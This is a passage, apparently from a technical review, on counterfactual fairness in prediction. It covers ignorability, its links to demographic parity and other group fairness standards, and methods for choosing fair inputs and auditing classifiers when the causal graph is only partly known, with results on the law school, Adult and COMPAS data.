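If A has no measured cause and no hidden common cause, the data resemble data from a randomised trial in a precise sense. Let U be all the background variables except the one that determines A, and let X(a) be the features a person would have if A were set to a.

1. A is a root node, so only its own background variable determines it.
2. That variable is independent of U, so A is independent of U.
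3. The equations give X(a) = f(a, U). With a fixed, this depends only on U, so X(a) is also independent of A.

The conclusion is ignorability: the features people would have under a given value of A are independent of the value they actually have. It follows that

P(X(a) = x | A = a′) = P(X = x | A = a)

The left side describes how group a′ would look if its members had belonged to group a. This can't be observed, but the right side can, because it describes how group a actually looks. Similarly, when researchers in a drug trial assign the drug at random, they can use the treated patients to learn how the untreated ones would have responded on average.

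In the test-score example, X = 2A + U. If U averages 3 in both groups, group 0 has an average score of 3 and group 1 an average of 5. The gap of 2 equals the effect of A. Suppose instead that wealthy families are more common in group 1 and that wealth raises U, so U averages 4 there. Group 1 then averages 6, and the gap is 3, although A still adds only 2 points. Ignorability fails because the members of group 1 would have averaged 4 if they had been in group 0, while the actual members of group 0 average 3.

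Fawkes and colleagues found that almost all the models in the literature on counterfactuals and fairness imply ignorability, though this is often unstated. They doubt that ignorability holds in most of the datasets, even for sex, because sex can affect who ends up in the data.

### From counterfactual fairness to demographic parity

Fawkes et al. and, independently, Rosenblatt and Witter proved that under ignorability, every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The proof below is for predictors that use only the features, A, and possibly some independent randomness.

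1. In group a′, setting A to a′ changes nothing, so the actual prediction Ŷ equals Ŷ(a′).
2. By ignorability, Ŷ(a′) has the same distribution in group a as in group a′.
3. By counterfactual fairness, Ŷ(a′) and Ŷ(a) have the same distribution for each record in group a. Averaging over the records, they have the same distribution in group a as a whole.
4. In group a, Ŷ(a) equals the actual prediction.

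The actual predictions therefore have the same distribution in both groups.

If a predictor violates demographic parity, then either it is not counterfactually fair or ignorability fails, so modellers can check for these failures by testing parity. Rosenblatt and Witter ran such a test on the law school data, comparing predictions across the four combinations of race and sex. They detected no difference between groups for the Level 2 predictor, which uses inferred knowledge (p = 0.95), but found a clear difference for the Level 3 predictor, which uses residuals (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). They describe Level 3 as "ostensibly" satisfying counterfactual fairness without satisfying parity. Silva objects that such a statement means little if the causal model is wrong, and the test result suggests that this model is wrong. For example, regressing scores on race and sex does not remove differences in spread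 or effects specific to one combination of race and sex, so the residuals can still depend on the group, contrary to the model.

Counterfactual fairness also inherits a weakness of parity. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than of men, largely because women applied to more competitive departments. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the pooled data disappears or reverses within subgroups. Suppose one department admits 60% of its applicants and another 20%, regardless of sex. If three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women apply to the easier department, the university admits 50% of the men and 30% of the women.

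*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity in this setting if there are no hidden common causes. The unequal admission rates therefore show that admissions were not counterfactually fair, even if every department ignored sex. Some people will agree with that verdict, because society may have steered women towards certain subjects. For those who consider the choice of department legitimate, Kusner and colleagues suggest a modified definition that counts only the effects of sex along paths the modeller judges unfair.

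### Where the step to parity breaks

A counterfactually fair predictor can violate parity when A has an ancestor, such as region of birth when A is religion. Suppose half the population was born in the north and half in the south, and that 80% of northerners but only 20% of southerners have religion A = 1. A lender who approves everyone born in the north, and no one else, is counterfactually fair but approves 80% of one religious group and 20% of the other. The proof fails at step 2 because the decision a person would get under a given religion is the same as the one they actually get, and the approval rate differs between the groups.

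Fawkes and Evans prove that a weaker form of parity still holds. A counterfactually invariant prediction is independent of A among people who match on a "valid adjustment set". Such a set blocks every non-causal route between A and the prediction, and contains no variable on a causal route and no consequence of such a variable. Region is a valid adjustment set here, and within each region approval is independent of religion, since the lender approves every northerner and no southerner.

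Declaring region a sensitive attribute restores the original result if region has no ancestors or hidden common causes. The definition then covers changes in religion and region together, and the lender's rule fails it.

A hidden common cause is more dangerous because the modeller may not notice it. In the example where wealth raises U in group 1, the fair predictor is still X − 2A, which averages 4 in group 1 and 3 in group 0. A modeller who assumes ignorability will attribute the whole gap of 3 points to A and use X − 3A. If the scores differ between the groups only in their average, this predictor satisfies demographic parity exactly. But it gives 2 for an applicant with A = 1 and X = 5, and would give the same applicant 3 if A were 0, so it is not counterfactually fair.

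Fawkes and colleagues show that this conflict is general. They prove that if ignorability holds in a population but fails in a sample drawn from it, some counterfactually fair predictor violates parity in the sample. One such predictor outputs a random draw of the score a person might have had under a particular value of A. Changing the person's group would not change the distribution of this output, but its average differs between the groups whenever the average hypothetical score does.

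### Is parity enough?

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue for the converse, that any predictor satisfying parity is counterfactually fair after a "trivial" modification. They declare the predictor's output to be the background variable U. Since the output satisfies parity, it is independent of A, as a background variable should be. They define a new predictor that outputs U. Intervening on A does not change background variables, so it does not change the new prediction. Having proved both directions, they conclude that the two standards are basically equivalent.

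Silva replies that calling a quantity a background variable does not stop A from influencing it. Because the output was computed from X, changing A can change the output if A influences X. Statistical independence does not rule this out, as the earlier case of an applicant with two loosely related background values showed.

Silva's own version of that case gives each person two potential scores, X₀ if A were 0 and X₁ if A were 1. Both are normally distributed, with correlation ρ between them. A is ignorable, and the predictor reports how many standard deviations a person's score lies above or below the average of their group:

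Ŷ = (X − μ_A)/σ_A

These predictions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, so parity holds. An applicant in group 0 whose score is two standard deviations above average has a prediction of 2. Given her actual score, her prediction under A = 1 is normally distributed with mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ². If ρ = 0.5, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.75.

| Correlation ρ | Mean prediction under A = 1 | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 2 |
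|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0% |

Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to be exactly 2 in both worlds, which happens only in the top row. But all four rows fit the same data, including data from a randomised experiment.

Fawkes and Evans show that parity guarantees little for yes-or-no decisions. If a lender approves half of each group, the data are compatible both with every decision staying the same when A changes and with every decision reversing. An approval rate further from half narrows this range. If the lender approves 30% of each group, at least 40% of people must keep the same decision, because at most 30% can switch in each direction.

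Parity leads to counterfactual fairness under stronger assumptions. Silva gives the example X = A + ε, where ε is the same for a person in both worlds. A linear predictor λ₁A + λ₂X equals (λ₁ + λ₂)A + λ₂ε, and it can be independent of A only if λ₁ = −λ₂. The predictor is then λ₂ε, which does not change with A. This result depends on both the causal assumption that ε is shared and the restriction to linear predictors. Without that restriction, if ε is symmetric around zero, a predictor that equals ε in one group and −ε in the other also satisfies parity, but it changes sign whenever A changes.

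Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipate the objection. They acknowledge an earlier result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that parity does not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model, but say that they are free to choose the model. On this reading, their theorem is that for every predictor satisfying parity, there is some causal model under which it is counterfactually fair. That is true, but Silva is right that it does not make the two standards equivalent, because an applicant wants to know whether the prediction would change under the model that describes her own life.

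Their practical case for simple methods is stronger. They adjusted ordinary predictions to satisfy parity by standardising them within each group or by matching percentiles. On the law school data, this gave errors (RMSE) of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge-based predictor and 0.908 for the residual-based one. The adjustments also preserve the original predictions' ranking of people within each group, which the causal methods do not. Percentile matching would make a single score counterfactually fair if people kept their rank, as in the ρ = 1 row, but the data cannot confirm that they do.

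The claim of equivalence has nonetheless spread. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) presents it as an established result and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

### Optimal transport and parity at each level of ability

Percentile matching is the simplest case of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total change. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* replaces causal counterfactuals with optimal transport. The method pairs members of one group with members of the other so that the paired records are as similar as possible overall, and treats each person's partner as their counterfactual. When each record is a single score and change is measured by squared distance, this pairs people at the same percentile. In the test-score example, an applicant with a score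 of 5 gets a partner with a score of 3, the same as the causal counterfactual. In Silva's example with ρ = 0.5, the method would still pair equal percentiles, but the partner's score would no longer reliably indicate the person's own score in the other group.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, from May 2026, finds a positive link between the two standards by applying parity separately at each level of a hidden quantity V. In its main example, V is a student's ability, and coursework X depends on ability, sex and chance. The result needs three assumptions: V is independent of the sensitive attribute A (here, sex), X and A together determine V exactly, and chance events are redrawn in the hypothetical world instead of copied from the actual one.

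Under these assumptions, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when

P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a′)

for every ability v and every possible prediction y. Abduction recovers v from the student's record. Changing A and redrawing chance then produces the record of a random student with the same ability in the other group. Counterfactual fairness compares the predictions for such students with those for students of the same ability in the original group, and the formula says that the two distributions match. Averaging over v gives ordinary parity, because V is independent of A. Ordinary parity does not give the formula, since differences at one level of ability can offset differences at another.

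Redrawing chance avoids Silva's problem. Given v, a student's coursework in one world provides no further information about their coursework in the other, so no unknown correlation remains. But redrawing chance also makes the definition more lenient. Of two equally able students of the same sex, the one with a noisy neighbour may get a lower predicted grade, and the predictor still counts as fair if such bad luck lowers grades equally often in the other group.

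The method corrects the predictions of any existing model f.

1. Recover the student's ability v.
2. Find the percentile r of the student's prediction among students of the same group and ability.
3. Look up the prediction at percentile r for each group at that ability.
4. Average these predictions, weighting each by the group's share of the population.

Suppose a student's predicted grade is 70, which puts her at the 80th percentile among women of her ability. If the 80th percentile among equally able men is 60 and the groups are the same size, her corrected grade is 65. A man at the 80th percentile also gets 65. When f is the best unconstrained predictor and its predictions vary continuously, this correction gives the lowest squared error of any predictor that is fair in this sense. A modeller can also apply only part of the correction. An equal average of the original and corrected predictions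 leaves a quarter of the original unfairness, measured as a squared distance between the groups' distributions.

In practice, few students share exactly the same ability, so the method groups them by intervals of ability. The intervals need to be narrow enough that students in each have similar ability, but wide enough to contain enough students to estimate percentiles well. With the best width, the bound on the remaining unfairness is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

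On the law school data, the ability-based correction and a standard transport method that enforces only overall parity were about equally accurate, with errors about 5% above the unconstrained model's. With the Level 2 estimate of ability, the correction left 0.9% of the original unfairness at fixed ability, and the overall-parity method left 8.8%. When a neural network estimated ability instead, the correction left 20%, and the overall-parity method made the unfairness more than 16 times worse. Both the correction and the measure of its success depend on the estimate of ability.

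### Which group standard fits which setting

Other group standards also use the actual outcome Y. Equalized odds requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome. Calibration requires outcomes to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same prediction. Anthis and Veitch argue that how bias entered the data determines which standard corresponds to counterfactual fairness.

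In each of the three settings considered, a counterfactually fair predictor relies on W, the part of the record that the sensitive attribute A does not influence.

In the first, called measurement error, the recorded outcome is wrong in a way that depends on A. Race may affect whether police record a crime, for example, but not whether someone commits one. W is then independent of race, so predictions based on W satisfy demographic parity.

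Selection on the label means that the outcome and A both affect who enters the data. Suppose sick people and rich people are more likely to have laboratory tests. Among those tested, a poor person is then more likely to be sick than a rich person. W predicts sickness, so it also becomes associated with wealth, but only through sickness. The association disappears among people with the same health status, which gives equalized odds.

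With selection on predictors, W and A affect who enters the data. For example, people's finances (W) and race (A) may both affect whether they become customers of a bank, which creates an association between finances and race among its customers. If repayment depends only on finances, race gives no further information about repayment once the prediction has captured those finances, so the prediction satisfies calibration.

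Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult census data by adding an artificial attribute and creating each kind of bias. They then measured how far a counterfactually fair predictor was from meeting each standard.

| Source of bias | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 0.001 | 0.091 | 0.816 |
| Selection on the label | 0.132 | 0.002 | 0.223 |
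| Selection on predictors | 0.143 | 0.079 | 0.004 |

In each row, the standard the theory implies has by far the smallest gap. Parity fails in both selection settings, even though A has no causes, because selection breaks ignorability in the sample.

The fair predictor was also sometimes more accurate on data without the artificial bias. After training on data with measurement error, it classified 82.0% of people correctly, against 80.3% for a predictor that used everything. With selection on the label, the figures were 86.6% and 85.7%, and with selection on predictors there was no difference. So when the bias lies in the training data, fairness need not reduce accuracy on unbiased data. Since the researchers built the biases to match their causal graphs, the experiment does not show how often real datasets fit those graphs.

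The theory also requires that A have no common cause with the features or the outcome, and that its association with the outcome be "purely spurious". An association is purely spurious if, once A and W are known, the rest of the record gives no further information about the outcome. If race affects schooling and schooling affects income, the theory does not cover a model that predicts income from schooling.

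Anthis and Veitch also need faithfulness, the assumption that causal effects do not exactly cancel, to conclude that a predictor meeting the group standard is counterfactually fair. Exact cancellation may be rare in nature, but training that enforces parity selects for it. The standardised score in Silva's example is one such cancellation. Meeting the right group standard is therefore good evidence of counterfactual fairness only if nobody designed the predictor to meet it. The link to calibration also requires the prediction to retain everything in W that bears on the outcome. A predictor that gives every bank customer the same score is counterfactually fair but not calibrated, because repayment rates differ between the groups.

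When A has common causes with other features, as in these photographs, training a classifier to be more counterfactually fair can widen the gap between groups. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used an image-editing model to change the apparent sex of people in photographs, and human annotators discarded the poor edits. Training a classifier that detected blond hair to give the same answer for both versions of a photograph reduced the share of answers that changed from 10.3% to 2.5%. But the largest gap between the sexes in its answers for people with the same hair colour, which would be zero under equalized odds, rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. For a classifier that detected smiles, the share of changed answers fell from 18.1% to 9.2%, while the gap rose from 7.7 to 8.7 points.

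Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length. In a photograph, "sex" means visible characteristics such as a beard or the shape of a jaw. These correlate with hair length but do not cause it, so the edits leave hair length unchanged. A classifier can then rely on hair length, give the same answer for both versions of a photograph, and still treat men and women differently on average. Jung and colleagues found that ordinary training made a classifier less sensitive to such features than training for counterfactual fairness did. When they also trained the fairness-trained classifier to learn from an ordinary one, it improved on both standards.

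## Choosing fair inputs when the causal graph is only partly known

To apply the non-descendant lemma, a modeller has to know which variables the sensitive attribute A does not influence. Experts seldom agree on a complete causal graph, and ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Causal discovery algorithms narrow the choice by searching data for statistical patterns, but they usually leave the direction of some arrows open. Even then, assuming that A has no ancestors is often enough to tell which variables it does not influence.

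### Why data leave some arrows undirected

Many discovery algorithms look for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among people with the same value of the third, knowing one gives no information about the other. Suppose A is sex, B is weekly study time and C is a test score. The data show that A and C are associated, but that they are independent given B. Three graphs produce this pattern:

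- A → B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A ← B → C

More data on the same three variables would not help a modeller choose between the candidate graphs. That would require strong assumptions about the equations, for example that they are linear with non-Gaussian noise.

In the remaining arrangement, A → B ← C, B is called a collider because two arrows meet there. This arrangement would make A and C independent overall but associated given B, which is the opposite of what the data show. For example, smoke and electrical faults can both set off an alarm. They are unrelated in general, but if the alarm is ringing and there is no smoke, a fault becomes likely. Because the other arrangements don't produce this pattern, data can reveal a collider when the two variables pointing into it have no edge between them.

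A partly directed graph summarises what the data determine. An edge has an arrow if it points the same way in every graph that fits the data, and is undirected otherwise. In the example, the result is A – B – C. Modellers can add background knowledge about particular arrows, then use a standard set of rules to find which other directions follow.

In their 2022 paper, Zuo and colleagues classify variables by comparing all the graphs that remain possible:

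- A definite descendant of A is a descendant of A in every graph.
- A definite non-descendant of A is a descendant of A in none of them.
- A possible descendant of A is a descendant in some graphs but not in others.

In the chain A – B – C, study time and the test score are both descendants of sex in the first graph, and neither is a descendant in the other two, so both are possible descendants.

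Now suppose A is a root node. The edge between A and B must then be A → B. If the other edge were B ← C, B would be a collider, which the data rule out, so that edge must be B → C. This leaves only the first graph, so both variables are definite descendants of sex.

### A test for definite descendants

Listing every possible graph quickly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. Zuo and colleagues instead classify a variable W directly from the partly directed graph, by examining how A might influence it.

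A path from A to W is possibly causal if no arrow between any two variables on it points back towards A. A path has no shortcuts if no edge joins two non-consecutive variables on it. The critical set of A with respect to W contains the first variable after A on each possibly causal path from A to W that has no shortcuts. Any influence of A on W must pass through at least one of these variables.

Zuo and colleagues prove that W is a definite descendant of A exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

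- The partly directed graph has an arrow from A to a variable in the critical set.
- The critical set contains two variables with no edge between them.

The first condition is enough because, as in the chain, once the first edge of the path points away from A, each later edge must point towards W. Otherwise there would be a new collider.

A graph with the edges A – P, A – Q, P → W and Q → W, and no edge between P and Q, shows why the second is enough. The critical set for W is P and Q. If both pointed into A, they would form a collider there, and we would have detected it from the data. A must therefore point to at least one of them, and both point to W, so W is a definite descendant of A even though P and Q are each only possible descendants.

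The algorithm finds the critical set by searching outwards from A.

1. Start a path along every edge at A that is not an arrow into A.
2. Extend each path along edges that could point away from A, skipping any variable that has its own edge to A.
3. When a path reaches W, add its first variable to the critical set and drop the other paths that start with that variable.
4. If the critical set is empty, classify W as a definite non-descendant. If it meets either condition above, classify W as a definite descendant. Otherwise, classify it as a possible descendant.

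Repeating this for every variable takes time at most proportional to the product of the number of variables, the number of edges, and the number of A's neighbours that do not point into A.

The predictor that Zuo and colleagues call Fair uses only definite non-descendants of the sensitive attribute, so it is counterfactually fair whichever possible graph is true. Their FairRelax predictor also uses possible descendants. This improves accuracy but may break counterfactual fairness, because some of those variables may be actual descendants.

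### What the root node assumption settles

If the sensitive attribute A is a root node, every other variable is either definitely a descendant of A or definitely not one. This leaves no "possible descendants", so Fair and FairRelax are the same predictor, and a modeller can proceed as if the whole graph were known. This result follows from the test in three steps.

1. No arrow points into A, so every edge at A points away from it. All of A's neighbours are therefore its children.
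2. The critical set contains only neighbours of A. If it is not empty, it contains a child of A, so W is a definite descendant.
3. If the critical set is empty, W is a definite non-descendant.

To choose the inputs, the modeller follows the arrows from A and discards every variable they reach. Some edges may still be undirected. For example, if A, P and Q all have edges to one another, the assumption gives A → P and A → Q but leaves P – Q undirected. The direction of that edge does not affect the choice of inputs, because P and Q are both descendants of A.

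The proof requires only that no edge at A be undirected, which is a weaker condition than the no-ancestor assumption. Suppose A is religion and a modeller knows that region of birth influences it. No possibly causal path from religion can start with the edge between them, so the critical sets still contain only children of religion, provided the direction of every other edge at religion is also known. The no-ancestor assumption is the easiest way to meet this condition, because that one judgement directs every edge at A.

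The assumption that the sensitive attribute A has no ancestors can conflict with the data. If a discovery algorithm finds an arrow pointing into A, no graph that fits the algorithm's output has A as a root node. The modeller must then decide whether the assumption is false or the algorithm's output is wrong, perhaps because of a small sample or a hidden common cause.

### How the selected inputs perform

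Zuo and colleagues tested the general method on simulated data. They generated 100 random graphs for each of four sizes, from 10 to 40 variables, each with twice as many edges as variables. For each graph, they picked a sensitive attribute and an outcome at random and drew 1,000 records from linear equations. The attribute could therefore have ancestors, so these simulations did not rely on the root node assumption.

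The table gives the results for 10 variables. Unfairness is the average absolute change in a prediction when A changes. The researchers measured it once with the correct partly directed graph and once with a graph learned from the data. The Oracle predictor uses every non-descendant in the true graph.

| Predictor | Unfairness, correct graph | Unfairness, learned graph | RMSE, correct graph |
|---|---|---|---|
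| Full (all variables) | 0.288 | 0.264 | 0.621 |
| Unaware (all except A) | 0.200 | 0.203 | 0.637 |
| FairRelax | 0.023 | 0.084 | 1.031 |
| Oracle | 0 | 0 | 1.065 |
| Fair | 0 | 0.079 | 1.137 |

Fair had a higher error than Oracle because the whole graph was not known. This increase was small compared with the increase from discarding descendants, which raised the error from 0.637 for Unaware to 1.065 for Oracle. With 40 variables, discarding descendants raised the error less, from 0.601 to 0.766, and Fair's error was 0.800. In simulations with nonlinear equations, all five predictors had almost the same error.

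FairRelax was nearly fair when the partly directed graph was correct, and knowing more about the graph made it fairer. In another simulation with 10 variables, its unfairness was 0.075 when the true directions of 10% of the undirected edges were revealed, 0.023 when 30% were revealed, and zero when all were revealed.

Errors in the learned graph did more harm. Fair lost its guarantee, and its unfairness was almost the same as FairRelax's. The phrase "as if the whole graph were known" therefore applies when the partly directed graph is correct. A modeller who learns the graph from 1,000 records can still mistake a descendant for a non-descendant.

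The researchers then applied the root node assumption to real records of 395 students, with sex as the sensitive attribute, to predict each student's average mathematics grade from school, family and social information. They learned a partly directed graph, added the knowledge that age influences a student's school and whether the student gets extra support, and directed every edge connected to sex away from it. In the resulting graph, four variables were descendants of sex: study time, going out with friends, and drinking alcohol on weekdays and at weekends. The fair predictor used the rest.

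| Predictor | Unfairness | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.761 | 3.490 |
| Unaware | 0.250 | 3.482 |
| Fair and FairRelax | 0 | 3.509 |

Fairness barely reduced accuracy here. The errors differed by less than 0.03, while each predictor's error varied by about 0.3 between runs. But the unfairness score of zero is not independent evidence that the method works. To generate counterfactual students, Zuo and colleagues sampled one of the graphs compatible with the learned one and fitted linear equations to it. In any such graph, changing sex leaves its non-descendants unchanged, so a predictor that uses only those variables must score zero. If the learned graph had omitted an effect of sex on, say, school absences, this test would not have revealed the error.

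### Hidden common causes and selection

Zuo and colleagues assume there are no hidden common causes and no selection, because standard causal discovery algorithms do not work well when either is present. Their result therefore depends on both assumptions as well as on the absence of arrows into A.

Suppose family wealth, which is not in the data, is linked to a child's race and raises test scores. A discovery algorithm finds an association between race and scores and draws an edge. The root node assumption then turns the edge into an arrow from race to scores. If race had no effect on scores, scores would be a valid input under the non-descendant lemma, but this method would discard them. The predictor would still be fair, though less accurate. For methods that generate counterfactual records, the same mistake can make the predictor unfair, as it did with X − 3A.

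Some causal discovery algorithms allow for hidden common causes. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies one to COMPAS, a set of Florida court records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The researchers still ruled out in advance any arrow from a defendant's charge or prior convictions into age, sex or race.

### Keeping the descendants

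In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep all the variables and correct the predictions afterwards. Their method, CF-ICG, measures counterfactual unfairness on a partly directed graph and applies a rule to reduce it.

One approach measures unfairness among people who share a context, which is a chosen set of features. If the context is a person's entire record, this is counterfactual fairness for individuals. If the context is only age, the measure might be the share of 30-year-old women who would get a loan had they been men.

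Su and colleagues prove that the data determine the answer (that it is "identifiable") if the context contains no definite or possible descendant of A. Sex does not influence age, so changing the women's sex would not change which people the question is about. If there are also no hidden common causes, the outcomes of 30-year-old men can show what would have happened to the women.

The data may not determine the answer to a counterfactual question when the context includes a descendant of the sensitive attribute. Suppose sex influences test scores, and we ask what women who scored 5 would have scored as men. As in Silva's example of the two potential scores, different answers can fit the same data.

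When the context includes possible descendants of A, CF-ICG calculates a lower and an upper bound. Each possible descendant may or may not be an actual descendant, so two of them give four cases. The bounds come from the smallest and largest prediction probabilities across these cases. CF-ICG doesn't have to list every graph, because graphs that agree on the descendants of A can be treated together.

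The method finds the descendants of A using only the edges around A and some independence tests. It starts with the known parents of A and the neighbours joined to A by undirected edges.

1. If a variable is independent of A given A's known parents, it is a definite non-descendant.
2. If it remains associated with A given those parents and all the undecided neighbours, it is a definite descendant.
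3. It is also a definite descendant if it remains associated with A given the known parents and each largest group of undecided neighbours that all have edges to one another, taking one group at a time.
4. Otherwise, it is a possible descendant.

In the chain A – B – C, the score C is associated with A when we condition on nothing but independent of A given B, so C is a possible descendant of A. In the example with P and Q, W is still associated with A through Q when we condition on P alone, and through P when we condition on Q alone. W is therefore a definite descendant of A. The critical set gives the same result.

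The correction step starts with a classifier trained on all the variables. A second rule then keeps or reverses each decision with a probability that depends on the decision and the person's record. An optimisation program sets these probabilities to minimise errors while keeping both bounds on the effect of A within 0.05 of zero. The corrected decisions can be partly random, so a person might still get different decisions in the two worlds, as in the coin example.

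In a simulation with 20 variables, the bounds contained the true effect for all four contexts tested, but they were often too wide to be informative. For one context, the true effect was 0.146 and the bounds were −0.102 and 0.197. Three of the four intervals included zero, so those bounds alone could not show which group the classifier favoured, if either.

Su and colleagues also tested CF-ICG on three real datasets. The sensitive attribute was sex in the Adult census data, race in COMPAS, and sex in ACSPublicCoverage, a set of 205,458 American survey records used to predict who has public health insurance. Each cell gives accuracy, then unfairness.

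| Predictor | Adult | COMPAS | ACSPublicCoverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variables | 78.7%, 0.193 | 68.3%, 0.232 | 78.4%, 0.247 |
| Unaware | 78.0%, 0.153 | 68.0%, 0.226 | 78.2%, 0.229 |
| Fair | 70.4%, 0.097 | 63.1%, 0.188 | 71.9%, 0.077 |
| CF-ICG | 75.3%, 0.043 | 65.2%, 0.048 | 74.8%, 0.037 |

CF-ICG was more accurate than Fair on every dataset and had much lower measured unfairness. In the version of the Adult dataset used by Ma, Zhang and Guo, predicting the more common label for everyone was correct 74.5% of the time. If the proportions are similar here, CF-ICG's accuracy on Adult was little better than that of a constant prediction, which is perfectly fair.

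A more basic problem with the unfairness scores is that they depend on a causal graph that Su and colleagues constructed, because nobody knows the true one for these datasets. They learned a partly directed graph and deleted every arrow that pointed into the sensitive attribute, reasoning that the other features do not affect sex or race. They then picked one of the remaining possible graphs at random and treated it as the true one. The scores measure how well each predictor does if that graph is right, but not whether the method would be fair if the learning step or the deletions had introduced mistakes.

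Deleting an arrow is also different from reversing it. Suppose sex influences marital status, but the algorithm draws the arrow from marital status to sex. Reversing the arrow would make marital status a descendant of sex. Deleting it may leave marital status a non-descendant, so the "true" graph would omit a real effect of sex.

The deletions are justified by the claim that no other feature affects sex or race. If that is true, every undirected edge at the sensitive attribute must also point outwards, and by the result of Zuo and colleagues, no possible descendants would be left. It would still be uncertain how much each descendant changes with the attribute. But the case-by-case bounds are meant to handle uncertainty about which variables are descendants, and there would be none.

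A predictor that uses only non-descendants in the graph used for scoring should have zero unfairness, yet Fair scored between 0.077 and 0.188. Either Fair's inputs were chosen using a different graph, or the unfairness estimates contained substantial error.

### Settling for average effects

Another way to keep the descendants is to ask for less. Interventional fairness requires predictions to have the same distribution whether an intervention sets A to a for everyone or to a′:

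P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′))

Here do(A = a) means intervening to set A to a. Opposite effects on different people can cancel, as they did for the lender who used trait T, but a modeller does not have to work out what would have happened to each person. The definition can also exempt features that an employer may legitimately use, such as physical strength in construction work, by holding them fixed in both interventions.

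In *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) add to the training objective a penalty for the difference between the two distributions. They prove that, when no features are exempted, a partly directed graph determines these distributions if and only if no edge at A is undirected, which is the same condition that rules out possible descendants. If some edges at A are undirected, the method penalises the average unfairness over all valid ways of directing them.

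Their credit-risk example shows why such a method is useful. The data cover 32,581 borrowers, the sensitive attribute is age, and every other variable in the graph is a descendant of age. A predictor limited to non-descendants would therefore have had no inputs. The penalty let the researchers use all the variables and trade accuracy against the difference in predicted defaults between ages 23 and 30.

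An average can be low even when the predictor is very unfair under one of the possible graphs. *A Local Method for Satisfying Interventional Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graphs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) penalises the worst case instead. The method lists the possible sets of parents of A, because adjusting for A's parents is enough to separate A's effects from other associations. Neighbours whose edges to A have an undecided direction can all be parents only if they have edges to one another, since otherwise A would become a new collider. The method then estimates A's effect on the predictions for each possible set and penalises the largest violation.

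If A is a root node, its only possible set of parents is the empty one, so the average and the worst case are the same. Li and colleagues say that sex in the Adult data and race in COMPAS are root nodes, so they added an Open University dataset whose sensitive attribute, disability, can have parents. On that dataset, penalising the worst case gave an unfairness of 0.024, compared with 0.027 for penalising the average. Both figures varied by about 0.02 between runs, so this is weak evidence that the worst case is the better target. Li and colleagues drew the "true" graph at random from the learned one, as Su and colleagues later did.

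In their simulations, unfairness was higher when the sensitive attribute A had parents. Their method left an unfairness of 0.035 with no parents, 0.096 with two and 0.103 with four. The figures for Fair were similar, at 0.041, 0.099 and 0.113. Both methods had to learn the graph from data, and parents of A give an algorithm more chances to confuse the attribute's causes with its effects.

Learning the graph is harder for datasets with many variables, because the algorithm runs more independence tests and their errors accumulate. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, reduces the number of tests by learning a graph over groups of variables, such as all of an applicant's medical results. The method again penalises the worst case, and it splits a group if the arrows between groups do not provide enough information. In linear simulations with 45 variables in 15 groups, its remaining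 unfairness was 0.020, compared with 0.040 for the averaging method and 0.052 for the method of Li and colleagues. Its predictor was about as accurate as the averaging method's and more accurate than that of Li and colleagues. All three methods assume no hidden common causes.

### Auditing with many graphs

A modeller can also accept that the graph is uncertain and measure how much the uncertainty matters. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (January 2026) does this for existing classifiers in four steps.

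1. Draw many new samples from the data, with replacement, and learn a partly directed graph from each.
2. List every fully directed graph compatible with each result, and fit equations to it.
3. For each graph, generate everyone's counterfactual record and run the classifier on it.
4. Report the average share of decisions that change, with an interval showing how much it varies between graphs.

The procedure also measures how much the graphs differ from one another. If an arrow appears in a share p of the graphs, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 if the arrow appears in all or none of the graphs and 1 if it appears in half of them. The average over all the arrows gives a score for the whole graph.

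In a simulation, the researchers audited classifiers that predicted an outcome from two features, X₁ and X₂, without using A. They repeated the audit under different constraints on the graph. The table shows the share of logistic regression's refusals that would become acceptances if A changed from 0 to 1.

| Constraint | Refusals reversed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
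| No arrows into A | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

Without a constraint, the audit could not distinguish a fair classifier from a very unfair one. The no-ancestor assumption produced clear evidence of unfairness, and forbidding the arrow from A to X₁ produced equally clear evidence of fairness. A narrow interval shows only that the permitted graphs give similar results, which can all be wrong if the constraint is wrong.

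The researchers then audited three classifiers trained on COMPAS without race as an input. They ruled out arrows into race, age and sex. Under this constraint, changing a white defendant's race to Black would have turned between 27% and 42% of predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, depending on the classifier. Each classifier's interval was at most five percentage points wide. The intervals reflect disagreement between the learned graphs but not the possibility of hidden common causes, because the procedure assumes there are none.

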